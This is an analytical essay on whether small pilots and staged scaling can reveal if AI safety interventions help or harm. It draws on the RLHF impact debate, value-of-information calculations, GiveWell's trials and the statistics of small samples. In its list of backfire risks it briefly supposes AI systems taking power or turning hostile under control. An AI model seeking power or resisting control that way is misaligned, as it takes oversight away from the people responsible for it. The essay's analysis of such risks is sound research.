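# Small-scale pilots as a test of whether an AI safety intervention helps or harms

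## Interventions that might help or harm, and what a pilot is

An intervention is any deliberate effort to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence (AI), such as paying for research, campaigning for laws, testing new models for dangerous abilities or building safeguards into them. Some interventions may make matters worse, and nobody can reliably identify those beforehand. A cautious funder or campaigner can start small and expand only if the results are good. How much this protects against harm depends on whether any harm shows up while the intervention is still small.

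### A safety technique with a contested record

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF as safety research from 2017 to 2020 at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. He expected the simple version to run into trouble and wanted to get others working on the fixes. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, still defends that choice. He argues that researchers can hardly make progress on harder problems before somebody has the basic solution running, and that they learn more about how it fails by building it than by arguing about it. More ambitious proposals also reuse parts of RLHF.

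Critics of RLHF mainly argue that it made AI systems more useful and more profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replies that others would have developed it anyway and that safety researchers contribute little to total progress. His "wild guess" is that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

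In the discussion beneath *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka disagreed sharply with Christiano. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited RLHF with at least half of the product's impact. Christiano thought that ordinary training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT took off mainly because the public could suddenly talk to a model whose abilities it had underestimated. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at roughly $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was probably happy to accept that. But Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka thought the new money went more directly into building general AI than most investment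 does, and he gave some weight to the chance that the release had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. He later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that a product without RLHF was not commercially viable, though he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

Neither man denies that the work helped later research somewhat and caused some acceleration. They disagree about how large each effect was and how bad a few weeks' acceleration is. Because the effects pull in opposite directions, their relative size determines whether the total is good or bad. A small trial in 2017 would not have settled the disagreement. The first project went surprisingly well by Christiano's account, and the alleged harm occurred roughly five years later, through a mass-market product and the money that followed it.

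### Size, sign and expansion

The sign of an intervention is positive if its total effect is good and negative if its total effect is bad. The total includes spillovers, which are effects on people or organisations that the intervention did not directly reach. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether the total effect is good or bad. Someone who is sure that an intervention does good overall has no sign uncertainty, even if they are very unsure how much good it does.

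The difference matters when somebody wants to expand an intervention. Suppose one intervention does either 1 or 9 units of good, and another does either 15 units of good or 5 units of harm, with equal probability for each outcome. Both have an expected effect of 5. If both are made ten times larger and their effects grow in proportion, the first does 10 or 90 units of good, and the second does 150 units of good or 50 units of harm. The expected effect is 50 in both cases, so a funder who looks only at the average will see no difference between them. But the second now has a 50% chance of doing ten times as much harm as it could have done before, a risk that the first doesn't carry at any size.

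Uncertainty about size can still waste money. A funder who gets 10 from the first intervention may have passed over another project worth 60. That waste is serious, but it leaves the world no worse than if the funder had done nothing. If the effect is negative, the money is gone and every further dollar adds to the damage. A funder who knew the sign beforehand could take the gain of 150 and avoid the loss of 50. The expected improvement from knowing this is called the value of information.

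A pilot is a small version of an intervention, run partly to decide whether to run the large one. Staged scaling extends this by expanding the intervention in steps, with a decision after each one whether to continue, change it or stop. If a pilot shows that the second intervention above is harmful, the funder can stop after 5 units of harm and avoid the 50.

That calculation assumes that the small and large versions of an intervention either both help or both harm, which may not be true. A scale-only harm is absent from a pilot, or too small to see there, but appears once the intervention is large. If Habryka is right about RLHF, most of its harm was of this kind.

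### How likely is a negative sign?

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and works at the AI company Anthropic. In an interview recorded in July 2025 and published that October, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, host Rob Wiblin asked him whether a well-defined safety project could be 60% likely to do good and 40% likely to be neutral or harmful, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered that they were even worse than that. He said that the more considerations people discover, the closer the figure comes to "50+ε%", where ε (epsilon) is a very small positive amount.

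He gave reasons why even alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, might do harm. A promising method might draw researchers away from another approach that would have worked. It might succeed and leave people overconfident, or it might help a malicious group control its AI more reliably. The first may well be a scale-only harm, since a method has to become popular before it can crowd out other approaches.

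His near-even odds, though, are about whether an action improves the whole long-run future, over billions of years. For narrower aims, he accepted that 60/40 was more reasonable. He also said that bed nets against malaria would come out "very close to 50/50" if one judged them by their effects on all future generations. So part of the uncertainty comes from judging actions by their long-run effects and has little to do with AI. A one-year pilot can provide much more evidence about the narrower aims than about the far future.

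*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a post that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, opens by saying that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. A footnote acknowledges that this is a paraphrase, and Karnofsky never gave that number for himself. Taken literally, "worse than 51/49" leaves slightly more than 49% on the other side, but in Wiblin's question that side also included projects with no effect. The paraphrase also omits the reference to billions of years.

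A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects meant to benefit the distant future, reached a similar position. A possible donor of $300,000–400,000 had asked for reassurance that a gift would not do net harm. Speaking personally, the grantmaker declined to offer that reassurance and doubted that any longtermist action could have a high probability of being net positive, with "high" meaning above 70% or perhaps above 60%. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter enormously.) The grantmaker said that ten more years of thought might move the estimate almost anywhere between a little over 50% and about 90%. The doubt came from the long causal chain between an action and its effects. For example, persuading one senator to back one bill on the size of AI models helps only if a series of further assumptions holds.

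Whether many projects together are likely to do good, as people in this debate often assume, depends on each project's odds and on how independent the projects are. Suppose each project does one unit of good or one unit of harm, independently of the others. If each has a 60% chance of doing good, 100 projects have about a 97% chance of doing more good than harm overall. If each has a 51% chance, 100 projects have only a 54% chance, and it takes some 10,000 to reach 98%. If the projects share assumptions, so that the correlation between any two is 0.1, the chance of net good stays below roughly 53% in the 51% case and roughly 74% in the 60% case, however many projects there are.

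Karnofsky said that doubling all safety work at once would probably have better than 51 to 49 odds of doing good, because the errors of different projects partly cancel. The grantmaker disagreed, saying that the errors are highly correlated because many projects depend on the same few beliefs about AI, and that one exceptionally bad grant could wipe out the gains from all the good ones. On that view, funding many projects does not remove the need to find out whether each grant helps or harms.

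In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one defender of safety research found this view too pessimistic and offered a comparison. Two equally skilled teams are about to play an unfamiliar board game. One spends an hour studying the rules while the other watches television. Neither has any feedback yet, but most people would bet on the first. The defender argued that much technical safety research meets a low standard, which is to help on some plausible views and do no harm on any. One example would be an analysis of what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's memory. The defender expected governance proposals to be contested much more often.

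The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that planning is worthless. It is weaker evidence about whether a given project helps or harms, because publishing research can have side effects that studying a rulebook does not. The two camps also contradict each other less directly than it seems. An intervention with a 49% chance of doing harm can still be clearly good in expectation if its successes are larger than its failures, and Karnofsky himself thinks AI safety is probably the most important cause to work on. In *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on backfire, the compiler goes further and doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to tell, without an arbitrary judgement, even whether an intervention is good or bad in expectation. If that is right, a favourable pilot could not settle the question, because it covers only the effects that somebody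 thought to measure.

### Ways in which safety work could backfire

Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, collected the dangers that he personally takes seriously. They fall into four groups:

- Politics and power. Bad regulation could make things worse, and some policies could raise the risk of war between great powers. Activism could polarise people against the cause, which is one form of backlash. Central control of AI favours authoritarian rule, and dispersed control favours misuse. Keeping AI systems from taking power may also make it easier for a human group to take it, with possibly worse results.
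- Relations with AI systems. Attempts to control them could make them hostile. If they have morally important interests of their own, controlling them could also wrong them.
- The safety field itself. Weak or misleading work could give false reassurance or improve a company's image undeservedly, and a larger, more professional field might lose some of its integrity.
- Faster AI. Technical results, trained people, money and publicity could all feed race acceleration. Schmied adds that AI safety activity contributed, in varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

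Schmied puts the chance that the field has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", a number he says he holds very loosely. He left several better-known worries off his list, such as a loss of credibility if predictions of disaster fail, because he thinks they are minor. In the comments on a second posting of the list, he said that people in the field had known of every item, in principle, for several years, but that there are too many possible effects for anyone to have found them all.

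The entries on central and dispersed control are hard to settle with a pilot. *Quotes* reproduces an exchange in which Wiblin observed that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Somebody near the top of that range may accept concentrated power for the sake of safety, while somebody near the bottom will think the same policy creates more risk than it removes. They could agree on every result of a pilot and still disagree about whether the policy helps or harms.

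### Three forms of pilot

Small trials of AI safety interventions mostly take one of these forms:

- A trial grant is a small or short grant to a person or organisation, and it lets the funder observe what the recipient produces and who makes use of it.
- A limited deployment applies a safeguard or an evaluation to a few models, users or companies, and it lets the operators observe how often the measure works, where it fails and what it disrupts.
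- A narrow campaign takes one message or demand to one audience or place, and it lets the campaigners observe how that audience responds and whether opponents start to organise.

In each case, the pilot tests the safety intervention. AI companies also release products to a few customers first to learn whether the product is ready. A pilot of a safeguard may take place inside such a release, but it tests whether people are better off with the safeguard than without it. A model can do well with its first customers even if its safeguard achieves nothing or gives its makers unwarranted confidence.

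Adoption is the easiest thing to measure in these pilots. Brinkman's post *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness, and uses the term "hidden failure" for a project that has users, citations and funding but does no good. Users and citations are proxy outcomes, which are measured in place of the outcome that matters. Adoption cannot be negative, so in this formula effectiveness alone determines whether a project that is adopted helps or harms. A pilot that measures only adoption can therefore make a harmful project look successful, and expanding the project will then multiply the harm.

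## Calculating what a pilot is worth

A pilot is worth paying for only if at least one of its possible results would change what the decider does next. The standard way of putting a number on this dates from the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961, and Howard in 1966, defined the value of information as the difference between the expected payoff with the information and the expected payoff without it, as *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) recounts. In symbols:

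V = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[U(a) | r] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here a is an action the decider could take, U(a) is its payoff and r is a possible result of the pilot. The last term is the expected payoff of the best action given what the decider knows now. The first term is the average expected payoff of the best action after each result, weighted by the probability of that result. If the decider would take the same action after every result, the two terms are equal and V is zero, even if the pilot makes the decider more certain.

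### A worked example

A hypothetical intervention is worth +100 at full scale with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. The decision-maker can scale it or do nothing, which is worth 0. Scaling it immediately has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20, so without further information the decision-maker would scale it and accept a 40% chance of serious harm.

A pilot costs 2, which covers the money, the time and any damage that the pilot itself does. It reads the sign correctly 80% of the time. (How a pilot comes to be that accurate, or fails to, is a separate matter of measurement and sample size.) The possible outcomes have these probabilities:

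| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention is good | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Intervention is harmful | 0.08 | 0.32 |

A good pilot result raises the chance that the intervention is good from 60% to 86%, and a bad one lowers it to 27%. Scaling only after a good result is worth 48 − 8 = 40. The pilot therefore adds 20, or 18 after subtracting its cost. It also reduces the chance of doing harm at full scale from 40% to 8%.

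All of that gain comes from stopping after bad results. After a good result, the decider scales the intervention, as they would have without the pilot. A bad result occurs 44% of the time, and scaling after it would lose about 45 on average, so stopping saves 0.44 × 45, or roughly 20. But the decider also wrongly abandons a good intervention 12% of the time.

A pilot that was never wrong would be worth 40 before cost, because the decider would gain 60 from the good cases and lose nothing in the others. This is the expected value of perfect information, which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes from the expected value of sample information, the value of one particular set of data. The expected value of perfect information is a useful first check because it can be calculated without guessing the pilot's accuracy, and it rules out any pilot of this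 intervention that costs more than 40.

A pilot's value also depends on the starting odds. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model in which the best policy is to adopt a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, reject it if the benefit is below a lower one, and gather information in between. In the invented example, the pilot is worth its cost when the chance of a good intervention is between 22% and 78%. Its value peaks at even odds, where it adds 30 before cost. If Holden Karnofsky is right that the odds for AI safety projects are close to even, the field is in the range where pilots are most valuable, provided that they can detect the harm.

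### Harms that the pilot does not show

The calculation above assumes that a pilot is 80% accurate in every case where the intervention would be harmful, which is unrealistic if some harms appear only when the intervention is scaled up. Let s, the scale-only share, be the fraction of these harmful cases in which a pilot would not show the harm. In that fraction, the pilot gives a good result 80% of the time, as it would for a good intervention, instead of 20%. Across all harmful cases, the chance of a good result becomes 0.2 + 0.6s.

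Scaling after a good result is now worth 48 − 40 × (0.2 + 0.6s), which simplifies to 40 − 24s. The gain over committing at once is 20 − 24s.

| Scale-only share s | Chance that a harmful intervention gets a good result | Gain before cost | Gain after cost | Starting odds at which the pilot pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 18 | 22–78% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 14 | 12 | 32–74% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 8 | 6 | 40–69% |
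| 0.75 | 65% | 2 | 0 | 46–60% |

When s is about 0.83 or higher, the pilot is worth nothing, even if it is free. So many harmful interventions pass that most of those that fail are good ones that failed by chance, so the decider should scale up the intervention whatever the result. A decider who stopped after a bad result would do worse than one who had never run the pilot. At s = 1, stopping after bad results would cancel a fifth of all interventions at random and reduce the expected payoff from 20 to 16.

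Running more small pilots does not solve this problem, because repetition reduces random error but leaves s unchanged. With s = 0.5, one good result raises the chance that the intervention is good from 60% to 71%. If the decider repeated the pilot until random error had vanished, a good result would raise it only to 75%. The remaining 25% would be the chance that the intervention causes harm that appears only at scale.

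A pilot also provides no direct estimate of its own s, because the cases that count towards s look like successes. The decider has to estimate it from how the intervention is supposed to work and from what happened when similar programmes grew. A safeguard that blocks legitimate users will probably annoy some of them even in a limited deployment, so this harm is likely to be visible early. The harm that Oliver Habryka attributes to RLHF, by contrast, would count towards s. A rough estimate is enough, because the gain falls linearly as s rises and so only the average matters. Someone torn equally between 0.25 and 0.75 can use 0.5.

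### False reassurance

In the cases so far, a pilot could at worst waste the resources spent on it or stop a good intervention. It can do more damage when the decision-maker would otherwise not have adopted the intervention.

Suppose that an intervention has a 40% chance of being good. Committing at once is worth −20, so without a pilot the decider would do nothing. If s is 0, a good pilot result raises the chance to 73%, and scaling only after such a result is worth 32 − 12 = 20 before the pilot's cost. Now suppose that s is 1 but the decider believes it is 0. The pilot then gives a good result 80% of the time whether or not the intervention is good. After a good result, the decider is 73% confident and scales, although the true chance is still 40%. The expected result is 0.8 × (−20) = −16 before the pilot's cost and −18 after it, compared with 0 if the decider had not run the pilot.

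Even a decider who allowed for a scale-only share of one half would make this mistake. They would be 52% confident after a good result, would narrowly favor scaling and would face the same −16. The true share, s, also doesn't have to be 1 for the pilot to do harm. If the decider assumes a share of 0, the expected result is 20 − 36s, so the pilot does net damage, after its cost, whenever s is above one half.

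David Blackwell's theorem, a classic result in statistics, implies that more information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but only under certain conditions. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) sets out those conditions. The guarantee covers a person who takes the best action given their own beliefs and goals, and who judges the outcome by those same beliefs. It can fail if somebody else acts on the data or if a fixed rule determines the action. The paper divides the expected loss into the loss that would remain under the best possible use of the data and an "incompatibility cost", the extra loss from how people actually use it. In the example, someone who knew that s was 1 would ignore the pilot and get 0, while the misled decider gets −16, so the incompatibility cost is 16.

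Iqbal and Rainforth also give an exact condition for rules that depend only on the probabilities after the data have come in. More information is always harmless under such a rule if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities, meaning its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between any two of its points. A rule of funding anything with more than a 30% chance of success fails this condition in the invented example, where success and failure are equally large. Suppose an intervention starts with a 10% chance of being good and s is 0. The organisation would reject it without a pilot, but a good pilot result lifts the chance to 31%, so the organisation scales it, and the expected result of running the pilot is 8 − 18 = −10. The pilot does harm even though every belief is correct, because the threshold is too low.

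Mistaken beliefs also cause harm in other simulations. *2-Step Agent* (2026) modelled a decider who updates correctly on the output of a machine-learning tool but may start from false assumptions. Some of those assumptions made the decider more certain of wrong estimates of a treatment's effect. This added certainty led to harmful treatment decisions only where it moved the estimate across the threshold for treating. Similarly, in the arithmetic above, a misleading good result does no harm if the decider would not scale up the intervention even after a good result.

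A pilot can also fail to convince the person whose decision matters. In one of the simulations that Iqbal and Rainforth ran, a manufacturer inspects batches from 16 zones of a production lot before a consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer suspects four of the zones and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the lot is good. An inspection plan based on the manufacturer's own uncertainty usually stopped early, and the consumer then accepted fewer than 1% of lots, which was worse than inspecting at random. A plan based on the consumer's doubts sent 96% of its first five inspections to the suspected zones and cut the average loss by more than half. A similar problem arises when someone pilots an AI safety intervention in the hope that a government or larger funder will expand it. The pilot needs to measure the harms that worry the government or funder, even if the people running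 it consider those harms unlikely.

### The cost of waiting

A pilot takes time, and the intervention may matter less by the time the results arrive. Let d be the fraction of the full-scale stakes that remains after the wait, so that the intervention is worth +100d or −100d. With starting odds of 60% again, the pilot yields d × (40 − 24s) − 2, while committing at once still yields 20. The pilot is worth running only if d is at least 0.55 when s is 0, and at least 0.79 when s is 0.5. When s is 0.75, any loss from delay makes committing at once the better choice.

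These fractions are easier to judge as times. If the stakes halve every twelve months, a pilot has about ten months to report when there are no scale-only harms, and about four months when s = 0.5.

If the starting odds are instead 40%, the alternative to the pilot is to do nothing, and there is no benefit to doing nothing early. With s = 0, the pilot is then worth running as long as d is at least 0.1. Under the same twelve-month halving, the decider could wait more than three years. Urgency is therefore a much weaker reason against a pilot when the decider would otherwise reject the intervention than when they would otherwise scale it today.

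Research on chemical safety has formalised the same trade-off. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypothetical toxicity tests for a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. Test A costs $5,000 and takes a year. Test B costs $5 million and takes five years, but is considerably more precise. The comparison includes a regulator who starts with very little information and acts only on firm evidence that a risk exceeds a set level. For this regulator, Test B would be worth $36.7 billion and Test A $31.4 billion if both results arrived immediately. When the model includes the delay, Test A is worth $28.9 billion and Test B $23.1 billion.

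That regulator can't act without new data, so even the slow test is better than none. Hagiwara and colleagues also modelled a regulator who weighs costs against benefits and will act on present knowledge. For this regulator, in the same scenario, waiting five years for Test B was worse than deciding at once. The two regulators differ in the same way as the 40% and 60% cases above. The dollar figures depend on invented chemicals and simplified assumptions, but the reversal requires only a slow test, a quick one and harm that continues while the slow test runs.

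A less accurate but faster pilot may therefore be better. In the invented example with s = 0, a pilot that is right 70% of the time and causes no delay yields 30 before cost. The 80% pilot yields the same amount if its delay reduces the stakes by a quarter.

Decision-makers can also reduce the loss by doing something useful while they wait. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* adds what the population gains during data collection to what it gains from the better decision afterwards. It recommends collecting data only if this total exceeds the value of acting on present information plus the cost of the research. Applied to staged scaling, this rule favours expanding the intervention a little during the pilot when it is likely to help, although doing so increases exposure if the intervention is harmful.

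How long an answer stays useful matters as much as how long it takes to get. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* examined whether to run a new trial of an alcohol intervention for people with HIV in East Africa. If health services would use the intervention for 20 years, perfect information was worth at most $14.8 million, and a trial might be worthwhile. If they would use it for only five or ten years, perfect information was worth nothing at the values the World Health Organization recommends placing on a year of healthy life there, because no result could have changed the decision.

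AI shortens both periods. Using data from February to June 2025, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. It began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but concluded in February 2026 that the new data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably made the tools look less helpful than they were. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than its early-2025 estimates indicated, but said that it had only very weak evidence of how much more (quoted in the blog post *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). The first finding may well have been right for the tools of its time, but a manager who relied on it a year later could have been wrong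 about whether AI slowed developers down or sped them up, and the follow-up trial could not settle the question.

METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. According to the blogger Dubach, METR estimates that this length has doubled about every 128 days since 2023. At that pace, the systems available at the end of a one-year pilot can handle tasks about seven times as long as the systems available at the start can, although METR cautions that its tasks are tidier than real work. A pilot that tests a safeguard on the earlier systems may miss a failure that appears only on the later ones. Such a failure has the same effect in the calculation as a higher s, so rapid progress can raise the d that a pilot needs while lowering the d that it achieves.

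How serious this is depends on the intervention. For a campaign about a bill, d may be close to zero after the vote. An evaluation method that becomes more useful as models grow more capable could have a d above 1, so waiting would not reduce its value. The speed of AI progress alone therefore doesn't determine whether a pilot is too slow. A funder has to ask what would be lost before the results arrive, and whether the systems in the pilot will still resemble those in use by then.

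### Askell's case for the less-tested option

In a 2017 talk, *The Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Amanda Askell argued that when two interventions have equal expected value, the less-tested one is the better investment. Cautious donors often prefer the one with more evidence behind it. *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information* (Askell, 2019) defends the same conclusion on the grounds that backing the less-tested intervention yields evidence that can improve later decisions.

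Her argument rests on what she calls resilience, which is how stable a probability is likely to be when new evidence arrives. Someone who has never seen a particular coin tossed and someone who has watched it land heads in about half of a million tosses can both put the chance of heads at 50%. Five heads in a row should change the first person's estimate considerably and the second's hardly at all. Information is worth more when probabilities are less resilient, because it is more likely to change a decision.

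Askell illustrates this with drugs that cost $100 per patient. Two well-tested drugs each add an average of five years of life. A new one, Drug C, adds either two years or ten, with equal probability, so its expected value is six years and a doctor who goes by expected value prescribes it. A $5,000 trial would reveal which figure is right. If it is two, the doctor switches to one of the older drugs and each patient gains three years, so the trial is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 years per future patient. Askell says the trial is a better use of the money than treatment if there are more than 2,000 patients. By her numbers, about 200 would be enough, since $5,000 would treat 50 patients with Drug C and add 300 years of life.

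The worst outcome in this example is a drug that helps less than its rivals. Allowing for harm strengthens the argument at first. Suppose Drug C either shortens life by two years or lengthens it by 14, so the average is still six. Discovering that it is harmful would then save seven years per patient, making the trial worth 3.5 years per patient.

The same test can be applied to the invented intervention. Suppose a well-tested rival is certain to be worth 20, the same as the expected value of committing to the untested intervention at 60% odds, and the decider can choose only one of them. After a bad pilot result, the decider switches to the rival. The gain from the pilot is then 28.8 × (1 − s), which covers the cost of 2 until s reaches about 0.93. Askell's conclusion therefore holds even when harm is possible and the scale-only share is large, because a decider who is indifferent between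 two options benefits from almost any evidence that favors one over the other.

But this result relies heavily on the two expected values being equal. If the true chance of a good intervention is 40%, the untested option is worth −20 while its rival is worth 20. A decider who believes the chance is 60% and follows a pilot with s = 1 can then expect −12, which is 32 less than the rival, before subtracting the cost of the pilot. Askell partly guards against this, because the figure of six years for drug C is already a sceptical reduction of the better result from its only trial. A similar correction for AI safety work would have to cover harms that nobody has yet observed in a trial of any size, with far less of a record to base it on.

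Low resilience also does not make a pilot worthwhile if the pilot cannot produce evidence that would change the estimate. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker's odds had very low resilience, but they depended on a long chain of later events, most of which a six-month grant would not test.

Two options with the same expected value can also differ in their risk of harm. With s = 1 and true odds of 60%, choosing according to the pilot is worth 20 on average, the same as choosing the tested rival, but it carries a 32% chance of harm at full scale. Anyone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good will prefer the rival. Askell only tentatively endorses the modest version of her view, that donors should explicitly include the value of information when they compare interventions. She describes immediate investment in promising but untested projects as the extreme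 version, and her argument doesn't depend on the first investment being large.

### How GiveWell uses the calculation

The charity evaluator GiveWell makes these calculations for real funding decisions. *How does research affect philanthropy?*, a presentation by Dan Brown, then a GiveWell programme officer, gives a typical example. A study costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of persuading GiveWell to move $10 million a year, for ten years, to a better programme. The money would otherwise go to programmes that do 10 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people, while the better programme does 11 times as much. Moving it would therefore add as much good each year as $10 million in cash transfers, or $3 million after allowing for the 30% chance. Over ten years, with later benefits discounted, that comes to about $24 million, or 12 times the cost of the study. Since 12 is more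 than 10, the study is a better use of $2 million than the programmes that the money would otherwise support.

The improvement from 10 to 11 is small, and the study is worthwhile only because it could redirect $100 million. The answer also depends heavily on the guess of 30%. At 20%, the study would be worth only about eight times its cost, and GiveWell would do better to spend the money on existing programmes.

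Brown gives one example of each kind of result. New Incentives pays caregivers in Nigeria to have children vaccinated. GiveWell spent $4 million on a randomised trial of the programme covering 167 clinics. The trial found an effect on full vaccination 1.7 times as large as GiveWell's previous best guess, and GiveWell has directed more than $100 million to the programme since 2020. No Lean Season encouraged seasonal migration for work. GiveWell contributed $250,000 to a trial that found no effect on migration in 2017 and an increase of 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22 to 40 points in earlier trials. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved and fell below GiveWell's threshold. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have directed $5 million a year to it.

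This kind of spending has grown. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) puts GiveWell's funding of new randomised trials at around $10 million a year and describes the calculation as one input among several. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26*, recorded in March 2026, gives a broader count of 18 grants made in 2025 specifically to inform later funding decisions, worth about $39 million in total. Recent grants of this kind include pilots of three variations on cash transfers, one of which adds new footbridges to markets and services. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* says that disappointing results are useful too, because they free money for better programmes.

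GiveWell writes down much of its reasoning before a trial begins, as its grant for a trial of reading glasses in India and Kenya shows. GiveWell's *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine* (2024) recommends up to $4.8 million and estimates that the information is worth 13 times as much as the same amount in cash transfers. Existing trials suggest that the glasses are 11 to 15 times as good as cash, but those trials covered workers in the occupations that stood to gain the most. GiveWell says that a poor result would lead it to move money elsewhere and that a good one would make large grants more likely. Its forecasts include a 55% chance that the glasses raise household consumption by at least 3% after two years and a 60% chance that the results lead to at least $10 million in grants. In the spreadsheet behind the estimate, GiveWell gives a 60–80% chance that it would fund glasses without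 any study, depending on how good the competing opportunities are.

An AI safety funder could copy this format by recording what it would do without the pilot, which results would change its plans and how likely each result is. It would find the numbers much harder to supply than GiveWell does. GiveWell can measure household consumption and use cash transfers as a benchmark for very different programmes, while a funder of AI safety work often has only a proxy outcome and a disputed account of how that proxy relates to the risk. GiveWell's bad results also resemble the one in Askell's drug example. No Lean Season was less cost-effective than the alternatives, and stopping it moved money from one useful programme to others. If an intervention might do active harm, a reliable bad result would be worth more than it was for No Lean Season, but an unreliable good result could also do more damage.

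The timetable would be even harder to copy. The glasses trial needs three years and nine months of fieldwork, and GiveWell gives only a 40% chance that the final round of data collection will finish on time, in June 2028. If the stakes of an AI safety intervention halved every year, a wait that long would leave d at about 0.07, too low to justify the invented pilot even at 40% odds, where the alternative is to do nothing.

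## What a small trial can and cannot detect

A pilot that correctly shows whether an intervention helps or harms 80% of the time, like the invented one above, is fairly good. Many small trials do worse through chance alone, even when they are designed and reported well.

### How often chance reverses the sign

If researchers repeated a trial with different participants, they would get a different estimate each time. The standard error measures how widely those estimates would scatter. If the trial is unbiased, about two-thirds of them would fall within one standard error of the true effect. Halving the standard error takes four times as many participants. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is more than about two standard errors (strictly, 1.96) from zero in either direction, because an intervention with no effect would produce an estimate that far away only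 5% of the time.

When the true effect is half the size of the standard error, the estimate has the wrong sign 31% of the time. Suppose a company tests a course meant to encourage engineers to report safety problems by comparing 100 engineers who took it with 100 who didn't. Half of those who didn't take it report a fault that the testers planted, and the course actually lowers the reporting rate by 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the comparison is about 7 points, so almost one trial in three will make the course look helpful. To get the sign right 80% of the time, the company would need about 290 engineers in each group. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, it would need about 3,200 in each.

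Waiting for a significant result reduces sign errors, but few trials will produce one. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the type S (sign) error rate as the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign, and power as the chance of getting a significant result at all. For an effect of half a standard error, its formulas give a type S error rate of about 9% and a power of 8%. Out of 1,000 trials of the harmful course, about 72 would show significant harm, 7 would show a significant benefit and 921 would show neither. A company that expands the course unless a trial shows significant harm will expand it 93% of the time. Requiring a significant benefit would almost always prevent this, but the company would also turn down 93% of courses that do an equal amount of good.

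Even a trial with thousands of participants can be too small. Gelman and Carlin discuss a 2007 study of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. The 8-point difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on the sex ratio at birth suggested that any true difference would be well below 1 point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant estimate from a study of this size would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and exaggerate the effect 25-fold on average. Measuring a difference of 0.1 points would take at least a million parents.

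A trial's reliability depends on the size of the true effect, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin advise researchers to take a plausible effect size from outside evidence and never from the trial itself, since a significant estimate from a weak trial is bound to be large. Where outside evidence is thin, as it is for most AI safety interventions, they suggest checking the trial's reliability across a broad range of effect sizes. A funder can do this before paying for a pilot, and the pilot is too small if it would be informative only about effects larger than anyone expects.

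Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, admits that he would not typically use these tools himself because he dislikes summarising data by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this because the 2014 paper firmly recommends the calculations. The disagreement matters little for a pilot because the 31% figure doesn't involve significance. In the earlier worked example, a pilot with that error rate would add about 9 units before cost, compared with 20 for the 80% pilot.

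### Harms too rare to appear

Suppose a pilot covers 20 cases and nothing bad happens in any of them. If the chance of a bad event is p in each case, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)²⁰, which is about 5% when p is 14%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the pilot therefore rules out rates above about 14%, but not lower ones. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for complications they have not yet seen. With more than 30 cases, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean cases, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

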